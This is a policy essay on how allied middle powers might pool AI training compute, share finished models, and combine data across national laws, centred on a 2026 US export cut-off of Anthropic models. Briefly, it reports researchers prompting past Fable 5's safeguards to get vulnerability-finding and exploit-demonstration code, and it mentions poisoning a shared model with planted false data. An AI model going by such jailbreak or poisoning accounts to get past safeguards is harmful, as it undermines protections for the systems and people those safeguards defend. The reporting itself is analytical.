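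Each exchange is as large as before, but exchanges happen far less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. Sites can also round the numbers before sending them. Using four bits per number instead of sixteen cuts the 160-second transfer to 40 seconds.

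Training at separate sites usually produces a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computation. The sites' copies of the model diverge between synchronizations, and their changes may conflict when the sites combine them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares this to merging separately trained models, a field with its own methods for reducing such conflicts.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) includes a test in which two machines trained a language model together. The model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34.1 when the machines exchanged data at every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.4 when they did so every 512. But with four machines, perplexity was lower with an exchange every 128 steps (33.3) than with one at every step (34.1). Differences of this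 size may partly be noise.

Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites an experiment by Charles and colleagues in which moving from one site to eight was as harmful as dividing the training computation by 1.5. At that rate, a coalition of eight equal members would have a pooling efficiency of about 0.67. Its pool would be worth 5.3 members' chips, still far more than any member has alone.

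By the same estimate, a pool led by the United States could lose more than it gains. If the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, it would be about 13 per cent when going from one site to two, while the other G7 members would add only 7 per cent more chips. The comparison is crude because the experiments used sites of equal size. But it suggests that an American developer should give allied chips other work, such as inference, unless newer methods have nearly eliminated the loss.

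Douillard and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo, a newer version of DiLoCo, with ordinary data parallelism on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. With eight groups of chips, it matched the ordinary method on standard text and image tests at every size. They add that DiLoCo compares better with the ordinary method as models get larger, which is encouraging because only large models need several sites. But the largest model they tested had less than a hundredth of the trillion parameters in the example above.

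### The largest runs so far

Developers have already trained sizeable models across distant sites. The table lists some of the largest recent runs, mostly taken from Epoch AI's reviews.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | How they exchanged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Contributors' machines on the internet | Every 100 steps, in 8-bit numbers |
| Consilience, by Nous Research | 40 billion | Internet | With low-communication methods |
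| Covenant72B, by Covenant AI | 72 billion | Internet; still training in December 2025 | A DiLoCo variant that sends only some of the numbers |
| Nvidia's test of May 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Data parallelism |
| Google's test of April 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | Decoupled DiLoCo at 2–5 gigabits per second |

Google's test is probably the best evidence of what allied data centres could do with the connections they already have. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the test ran more than twenty times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 198. Measured accuracy was almost the same, at 64.1 per cent against 64.4. However, the four regions used in the test all belonged to one company in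 one country.

The internet runs come closer to the political conditions of a coalition, because the chips had many owners. INTELLECT-1's contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for 7, which kept their chips busy 84 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which another developer trained with a similar amount of computation. That suggests a modest loss in quality, although the two models differ in size and purpose.

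*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that connect their own data centres and communities that train over the internet. Allied governments would fall between the two, with a few large sites like a company but separate owners like a community. One small precedent is a collaboration between GENCI, the French public computing agency, and the University of Bristol. Abecassis and colleagues cite it as proof that countries can already pool compute without one central operator, though it is partly about federated learning, a technique for training on data that must stay where it is stored.

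Epoch AI expects that training over the internet could technically reach frontier scale. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, trained with about 64 times the computation, and that sending results during computation would allow a further increase of about fourfold. It warns that nobody has tested all these methods together at scale and that some will fail.

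The largest training runs conducted over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models. That computation had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the networks would run out of chips to add. It was considering networks of volunteers and small companies, but a coalition of governments could run short of chips too.

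Some newer kinds of training are easier to split between distant sites. After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Distant sites can generate the attempts with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, and they send back only text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on such work, allies will find it easier to combine their chips.

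### Mixed chips, breakdowns and borrowed time

Allies will have different chips. Jupiter uses Nvidia's, while LUMI, a European public machine in Finland, uses AMD's. In ordinary data parallelism, every site must finish a training step before any can start the next, so a slow site holds up the rest unless it gets a smaller share of the data.

Decoupled DiLoCo relaxes this rule. A central synchroniser collects weights from whichever sites are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more data. Douillard and colleagues tested it on two types of Google chip. The slowest groups were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added some artificial variation. When the synchroniser waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When it waited for only one group, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell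 from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait that fit within the computation time brought the score back to 37.0 and still left no chips idle.

The model had 2 billion parameters, and one company made all the chips and software used to train it. Mixing Nvidia and AMD chips would take more engineering. Epoch AI thinks such differences are costly to manage but will not prevent large training runs.

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 79,000 has a failure about every seven minutes, and one of 1.2 million has one about every 26 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, a single failure can stop the whole run. In Google's simulations of 1.2 million chips, which assumed this failure rate, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for data parallelism that can keep running with fewer chips after a failure. (Google's announcement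 gives 27 per cent for data parallelism, but that is for a version that can't do this.) The gap was smaller with 150,000 chips, at 98 per cent compared with 88 per cent.

A training method that can continue after losing a site would also continue if an ally withdrew. If Japan took back its chips halfway through a run, the other allies would lose that computing power but keep the training already done.

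With this method, governments could also lend machines only when other users do not need them. In another test, Douillard and colleagues began with four groups of chips and added others intermittently, to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. Doubling the number of groups for half of the computation cut the training time by a quarter, which is exactly the saving expected if adding and removing groups wasted no time. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips did not shorten the run. The method could suit public supercomputers that are reserved mostly for scientists, though a coalition with a deadline could not rely on spare capacity.

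*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the exchanges in ordinary DiLoCo as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines. It replaces some of the exact averaging with approximate mixing between sites, and tests this on models of up to a billion parameters.

Allies would also have to agree on where to put the synchroniser, which holds the current version of the model. Every other site has a complete copy of the weights too, so secrecy again depends on the member with the weakest security. Allies could instead divide the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way by compressing data up to a hundredfold as it passed between layers. The main aim was to let small machines take part, but the same design might suit allies that do not fully trust each other's security.

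### What the chips could train

Multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss gives an estimate of the pooling efficiency. If eight equal sites exchange results every 500 steps over a 100-gigabit link, they are busy 97 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of that time is useful at the failure rate in Google's simulations. If the loss in quality leaves a fraction of 0.67, as the older estimate has it, the overall efficiency is 0.64. If Decoupled DiLoCo eliminates that loss, the efficiency is about 0.95. The figure for a very large model could lie outside this range, since nobody has published a low-communication run near the frontier.

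For the middle powers, either figure is high enough to make pooling worthwhile. Whether the result would be competitive depends on the number of chips, and the two counts differ greatly. The next table shows how long various pools would need for a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and for one ten times larger. If growth continues at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI reports, a similar lead at the end of 2026 would require roughly the larger run. The calculation assumes that an H100 achieves 30 per cent of its peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and that pooling causes no losses.

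| Pool | H100 equivalents | Grok 4-sized run | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter alone | about 24,000 | 13 months | 11 years |
| Six other G7 members, older count | 79,000 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Six other G7 members, rough newer figure | 900,000 | 11 days | 3.5 months |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta | about 500,000 | 19 days | 6 months |

At an efficiency of 0.64, the six allies' training time would rise from three and a half months to five and a half. That delay matters, but it would hardly make the run impractical. Under the older count, the allies could not complete the larger run at any efficiency.

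The newer figure is optimistic, however, because it is based on every chip in the six countries being available for this one purpose. If the governments could obtain only a fifth of them, roughly the public share worldwide, the larger run would take about a year and a half before accounting for any losses. By then the model would probably be out of date. A frontier developer also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and customers, so the pool would have to support more than the final training run.

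Better algorithms can recover some or all of what a coalition loses by training in several places, but they cannot make up for chips it does not have. A coalition of middle powers might still train a good model with the chips it has, particularly if it found a more efficient approach than its rivals. Keeping up with those rivals year after year would take many more chips, or access to chips that companies already own.

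## Sharing a finished model and the power to withdraw it

Sharing a finished model is much easier than training one across several countries. Sending the trillion-weight model from the earlier example to an ally over a 100-gigabit link would take less than three minutes and would only have to be done once.

Every ally can use its own copy of a finished model at the same time, whereas a division of troops can't defend both Poland and South Korea at once. Economists call goods that can be shared this way non-rival, and this is why finished models come close to the best-shot rule.

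In *Against Comparative Advantage*, published by Features and Targets, a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce writes that many people can benefit from a finished model at once, but only within the limits of the computing power that runs it.

### Why inference adds up like troops

Each data centre can answer users with its own copy of the model, which avoids the losses of joint training. An ally that joins with 1,000 suitable chips adds roughly 1,000 chips' worth of answers, and if it leaves, the others lose only that capacity.

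To contribute, an ally needs enough chips at one site to hold a copy of the model in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two H100s, while one with a trillion weights needs at least 25. An ally with 20 H100s could run ten copies of the smaller model but could not run the larger one unless it rounded the weights to fewer bits.

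Allies in distant time zones can meet their combined demand with fewer chips by sharing them. Suppose that Japan and Canada each need 100 chips by day and 20 by night. Without sharing, they would need 200 in total. But Tokyo is 13 or 14 hours ahead of Toronto, so a shared pool of about 120 could serve both if each country let the other's machines handle its requests. Real demand would not alternate so neatly, but some saving is likely.

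A small service, the Public AI Inference Utility, already works this way. It opened in September 2025 to give people access to models built by public institutions. One of its first models was Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anyone can download Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national and industry partners donate computing clusters, and that software passes each request to one of these clusters regardless of which country the cluster is in.

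Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports more than 115,000 chip-hours for that September, spread over 20 clusters in at least five countries. Over the month's 720 hours, that equals about 160 chips running day and night. Public AI compares this to a month of consumer use in a city the size of Geneva, which has some 200,000 inhabitants. At the same rate per person, Canada would need about 33,000 chips, more than Germany's Jupiter has. The comparison is rough and already dated, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

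National supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock, as Public AI points out, so a coalition could not simply switch its research machines to this work. The first partner Public AI names for the Utility is Amazon Web Services, an American company, so middle powers that wanted a service independent of the United States would have to find the chips elsewhere.

The partners share the work of running Apertus, but decisions about the model remain in Switzerland. The three institutions there have since released a new version, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps.

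### Three ways to share a model

The owner of a model can let an ally use it over a network, place a copy of the weights in a secure data centre in the ally's country, or publish the weights.

| | Hosted access | Weights in an ally's secure data centre | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon the ally can start | Within hours, if the owner has spare chips | Perhaps months, if the ally must first build or secure the site | As soon as it has downloaded the file and found chips |
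| Who supplies the chips | Usually the owner or its cloud partners | The ally | Each user |
| What the owner controls | Who uses the model, for what, and in which version | Whatever the agreement allows it to inspect and enforce | Almost nothing beyond the terms of a licence |
| Whether the owner can take it back | Yes, at once | Only if the ally deletes its copy | No |

Hosted access gives the owner a good deal of information as well as control. Anthropic, for example, runs automated filters on requests to its most capable models and by default keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. A defence ministry might not want a foreign company to hold its questions for a month. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one partial remedy, a system that runs the same checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

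A model's owner keeps control even if the servers move to the ally's territory. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) advertises regional service to European customers who want to choose where their models run. An American company could also run its models in Frankfurt and still switch them off from California. The ally gains control only if it holds the weights and can run them without the owner's help.

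Even then, the owner keeps some power, because it can withhold the next version. An ally cut off in January could keep using January's model, but that model would fall further behind every month. By the estimates discussed below, published models catch up with the frontier in about four to seven months, and after that the old copy would give the ally little that it could not download.

### The risk of a leak

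Each additional copy of the weights raises the risk that one will be stolen. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that ten allies each hold a copy and that each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that all ten stay safe is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. To bring the group's risk back down to 5 per cent, each ally would have to cut its own yearly risk to about 0.5 per cent.

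One careless member can account for most of the group's risk. If nine holders each have a risk of 1 per cent and the tenth has a risk of 20 per cent, the group's risk is 27 per cent. If the coalition gives the tenth member hosted access instead of a copy, the group's risk falls to just under 9 per cent. That member may resent being the only one whose access the others can end.

The calculation treats thefts as independent, but ten data centres that run the same security software might share a flaw. That makes a year with no thefts more likely than the calculation suggests. It also means that a thief who gets into one site may get into several.

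The risk also depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. If open models catch up after four months, the coalition gains little by keeping them secret for longer. If each of ten holders has a 5 per cent yearly risk of leaking the weights, the combined risk over four months is about 16 per cent. Some owners would accept that in exchange for an ally's chips and goodwill, but they might not for a model that can break into other countries' computer systems.

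### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic has such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the general public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join once they met the company's security requirements. Anthropic had prepared the expansion in close collaboration with the US government, among others.

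The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body to join.

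On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which added strong safeguards against misuse, went to the public. Three days later, the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

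The government's stated reason was the risk of diversion. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

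In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and argued that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass that Amazon found gave a foreign intelligence service nothing new. But Anthropic also conceded that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and that someone would probably find a far more general one eventually. Officials who feared further bypasses therefore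 had some grounds.

The order's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had held in advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A rule of January 2025 extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access when the order treated such access as an export. The order also relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, a choice the Harvard Law Review found odd, and applied it to foreigners everywhere. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

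The restrictions were lifted in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

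On the same day, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limited release, and argues that the process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from users, including "global partners". There were 20 partners at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. The request followed a June 2 executive order that asked developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Participation was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

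The US government lifted the export controls on both of Anthropic's models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and significant computing power for testing them. Glasswing's partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the American organisations had regained access.

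### Access as a substitute for pooling

The allies lost little in those 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no tax office could have rebuilt its procedures around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. American customers lost Fable 5 as well. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the policy analyst Anton Leicht called the episode a "red herring" for the question of equal access, because Britain had no less access to Fable 5 than the American market did. He is right about Fable 5, but American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

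The episode is stronger evidence about who decides. The foreign partners in Glasswing had to pass a security check, and Anthropic wanted to serve them, but Washington overrode both within an evening with one letter. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, described the allies as collateral damage and said the administration had used its strongest tool on a domestic cybersecurity problem without seriously considering the effects abroad.

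That may not be the full explanation. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a report in Wired that the administration had objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China. If the report is right, all the other allies lost access partly because of one ally's access. Either way, a well-behaved ally could not have prevented the cut-off.

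Hosted access is still the fastest and cheapest way for an ally to get a frontier model, and it usually works. The supplier's interests also give the user some protection. Within two days of the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large American firms, had asked the government to reverse it. Allies may be able to strengthen those interests by hosting data centres or controlling supplies that American companies need. But a contract with a company cannot bind the government that regulates it. Kessler reminded developers in July that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

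If Japan had held a copy of the weights in a secure data centre, the United States could have forbidden Anthropic to update or support it, but could not have switched off the machines. Japan would then have had to decide whether to defy its most important ally. A copy would have given Japan some protection, because withdrawing the model would have required a negotiation between governments rather than an evening's work by Anthropic's engineers. However, the same fears of diversion would make Washington reluctant to let the weights leave the country.

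Only a model that the allies owned together would have been beyond the order's reach, and even that depends on where they trained it and whose chips they used. A coalition led by the United States needs such a model less, because the cut-off did not reduce its lead over China. For middle powers that want to depend on neither country, the June 2026 cut-off is the best argument yet for pooling, though pooling still costs as much as it did before.

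### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one instead. The further open models lag behind closed ones, the worse this substitute is, and estimates of the lag vary. The leading open-weight models in the recent tests are GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for general capability and cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, have also tested GLM-5.2.

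| Tester | Date of test or model | What it measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
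| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's figures here come from matching GLM-5.2 to closed models released in December 2025 and February 2026. The testers use different sets of tasks, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found a slightly wider gap in general capability than it had the year before, whereas AISI found a gap in cybersecurity that was narrower than the previous 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI likens the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which most offices could tolerate.

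The best fallback model is Chinese, which is awkward for a coalition against China. Its developer cannot recall a copy that an ally has already downloaded, but it can decide not to publish the next model. Apertus avoids this problem, though Public AI's ranking compares it only with other models from public institutions.

Some people therefore want the middle powers to build a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost. Leicht thinks this solves the wrong problem. Paying for a follower would be justified if the United States kept its best models to itself and those models brought a decisive economic or military advantage, but in that case, Leicht argues, a model that is months behind would not help. If the United States goes on selling its best models, a country is better off buying them and spending its money on using them well.

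He adds that closing the frontier would make it harder to follow. Followers learn from the leader's product by seeing what is possible and by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. They could do neither with a model they cannot use. The leader's researchers would also have better AI agents to write their code, so the gap would probably grow. A follower that did not rely on the leader at all would avoid this problem, but Leicht expects it to need almost as much money and talent as a frontier developer and still arrive four months later.

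Reed suggested presenting an allied, open-weight follower to Washington as a way to stop the world's best open model from being Chinese. Leicht doubted that the Americans would be pleased, because any dangerous capability they developed would be available to everyone, including terrorists, four months later. American companies would also have only those four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

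Leicht's dilemma is persuasive if the frontier is either permanently open or permanently closed. In June 2026 it closed for 18 days and then reopened. A country with an open-weight model ready could have kept most of its services running through such an interruption, or even a much longer one, and would have been under less pressure to give Washington whatever it asked for in return. Leicht grants that followers weaken American leverage a little, and that they are useful for tasks that don't need a frontier model or when a user wants to adapt a model to confidential data. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but would not build a major joint project around them.

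How useful a follower is therefore depends on the task. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap ones the "frontier premium". The premium is small for translating documents, but it may be large for a team defending a power grid against a state with the newest model, because the defenders have to keep up with their opponent. But many attackers will have only open models, and these are already dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used one, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack. A defender with the same model could at least look for the same weaknesses.

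Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj also questions whether there will be a single frontier to follow. AI may split into specialised models and hardware, and a country that had put all its resources into matching the best general model would then have made an expensive mistake. So far the same few American companies lead in most fields, but a middle power with unusual industrial data might well outperform them in a narrow one.

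An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, proposes a compromise called "AI latency". The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power has no bomb but could build one quickly. Europe would keep the people, institutions and computing power to produce a good enough model in a crisis, probably starting from an open-weight one, rather than compete at the frontier. This approach would cost less than a permanent race and does not depend on how long a cut-off lasts, but it would help little in Leicht's worst case, in which even a few months' lead is decisive.

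Latency also requires securing chips in advance. A country could download an open-weight model on the evening it was cut off from a closed one, but so could everyone else, and they would all need chips to run it. The chips that had been running the closed model would be idle, but most of them belong to American companies.

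## Combining data under different national laws

A country also needs data to adapt an open-weight model or to train a new one with others. Data is as easy to copy as weights, so the obstacles to sharing it are mostly legal and political, and they depend on the kind of data. Copyright law governs most public web text. Privacy and trade-secret laws restrict personal and industrial records. Secrecy rules and arms-export law restrict what armies and intelligence services collect.

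### Public web text

Allies gain little by pooling public web text because they can all collect the same pages. Suppose two allies each have 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about as many as DeepSeek used to train its v3 model, and 95 per cent of each collection also appears in the other. Together they have 15.75 trillion tokens if shared text is counted once, so the pooling efficiency is 15.75/30, or about 0.53.

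Copyright law varies between allies. Since 2019 Japan has let developers copy most published works for data analysis. The EU allows this for commercial purposes unless the rights holder opts out, and American courts decide case by case what counts as fair use. A coalition could train its model in the most permissive country, but under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU is expected to respect opt-outs, even if the model was trained elsewhere. A coalition that wants every member to use its model therefore has to consider the strictest member's law wherever it trains.

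### Personal data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a lawful reason to train a model on such information at all. If it wants to send the information outside the EU and its closest partners, it also needs one of these legal routes:

- **An adequacy decision.** The European Commission can find that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. It has done so for Britain, Japan and South Korea. For Canada the decision covers commercial organisations, and for the United States only companies that join a scheme called the Data Privacy Framework.
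- **A contract.** The sender can bind the recipient with standard clauses, but must first check that the law of the destination country doesn't defeat them.
- **An exception**, such as a person's explicit consent. Exceptions are narrow and suit occasional transfers better than bulk ones.

The GDPR is therefore less of a barrier between middle powers than it is reputed to be. If a French hospital can lawfully use its scans for training, it can usually send them to a British or Japanese partner. In December 2025, the Commission renewed Britain's adequacy decision until December 2031.

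The legal basis for sending data to the United States has been less stable. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and the people affected had too little legal recourse. A lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. If an arrangement is struck down, a company can move its stored records back to Europe, but a developer that has trained a model on such records can't easily remove what the model learned from them.

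### Why the location of the server is not enough

American law can apply to data stored in Europe. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if the servers are abroad. Congress passed the law during a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland.

Suppose a German hospital keeps its records with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, and an American court orders the company to disclose some of them. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may have another ground under the GDPR for transferring the records. If not, it has to defy either the American court or European law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Microsoft's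 legal director in France told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never make such a disclosure without French approval, though he said it never had.

The Act is narrower than some of its critics suggest. It does not give American officials open access to European data centres, and they generally need a warrant to read the contents of an account. A customer can also encrypt its files and keep the key. This protects stored data well, but chips ordinarily have to decrypt data to train a model on it.

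The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's investigators send orders for data directly to the other's providers. The agreements also give a provider a specific legal ground for challenging an American order that would break the partner's law. Washington and the EU began negotiating a similar agreement in 2019. A coalition that wants to avoid such conflicts of law can use a European provider, as long as that provider does too little business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction. It can also use a public supercomputer such as Jupiter.

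Industrial data, such as vibration readings from a turbine, often falls outside the GDPR because it contains no personal information. But a manufacturer may regard such data as a trade secret and see no reason to share it with a foreign competitor. The conflict over foreign orders can still arise, because the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data from foreign government access that would violate EU or national law.

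### Military data and originator control

The GDPR is not the obstacle to armies sharing sensor data. It does not cover national security, and a recording of a submarine's propeller is not personal data in any case.

Secrecy rules are a much greater obstacle. Governments classify information by how much damage its disclosure would cause. A foreign official normally needs a security clearance, a reason to know the information and a suitably protected network to receive it. The country that supplied the information often also keeps control over it, under a rule called originator control. If Norway gives Britain a recording under this rule, Britain may not pass it to Japan without Norway's consent.

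Originator control works reasonably well for written reports, because an official can delete a paragraph that came from Norway before sending the report to Japan. A model trained on recordings from ten countries has no separate Norwegian part to remove. Unless the ten agree in advance who may have the model, each can plausibly claim a veto over every new recipient.

Arms-export law also restricts data sharing. The American International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and technical data, including information needed to design, build, operate or repair weapons. An American engineer can break them by emailing a file to an ally, or by showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States.

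Australia, Britain and the United States have relaxed these rules among themselves under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021. Pillar 1 is a programme to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers other advanced technologies, including AI. In August 2024 the US Department of State (2024) created an exemption from ITAR licensing for the three countries, and it revised the exemption in a final rule in December 2025. Approved organisations can now exchange most defence items and technical data within the three countries' territory without a licence. More than 700 Australian and British organisations had gained approval by December 2025. The exemption can also cover classified material if the parties meet the usual conditions.

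The exemption has limits, however. It does not cover technologies on the State Department's excluded list, which the final rule did not shorten, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* reports the department's estimate that this list would keep about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain outside the exemption. Anything that a British firm makes from American technical data received under the exemption also stays under American re-export rules. If those rules apply to a model trained on such data, Britain would need American permission to share the model with Canada or Japan.

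### Lin-Greenberg's warning

In 2020 the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make it harder for allies to fight together. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as a briefing that gives a missile site's position but not how the sender found it. Training a model to recognise missile sites requires many of the original images, often with technical details about the sensor. Those details can show an ally what the sender's satellites can and cannot see.

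States have reason to be careful about sharing data. During the Vietnam War, American officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers in its services would pass it on. More recently, Turkey may have attacked Kurdish forces using intelligence that partners had shared for operations against Islamic State. Lin-Greenberg adds that an enemy could corrupt a model that all the allies rely on by planting false data in the records of the least protected ally.

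He also expected practical problems. The US military stored its own drone video on several networks and in different formats, and some of its contractors treated data from their equipment as their property. An alliance would multiply these problems. AI might also leave allies less time to agree on a response to an attack, and some members might trust the technology more than others.

But Lin-Greenberg thought allies could overcome these obstacles. He recommended formal agreements on data, common formats, and cryptographic methods that let allies compute a joint answer without revealing their inputs. Britain and the United States had made a formal agreement of this kind in 1946, promising to give each other raw intercepted communications continuously and without being asked.

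### What AUKUS and NATO have achieved

The best test of his argument so far is an AUKUS submarine-hunting project. All three countries fly the P-8, an American patrol aircraft that drops floating microphones called sonobuoys. In December 2023 Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported that algorithms supplied by Britain had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024) described a shared algorithm that would let the allies process one another's sonobuoy data.

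Breaking Defense also gives the size of each fleet, which shows who gains most. The table assumes that every aircraft collects the same amount of data.

| | P-8 aircraft | Share of the pool | Data in the pool compared with its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 85% | 1.2 times as much |
| Australia | 12 | 9% | 12 times as much |
| Britain | 9 | 6% | 16 times as much |

The United States gains more than the table suggests if Australian and British crews listen in waters that its own aircraft seldom visit.

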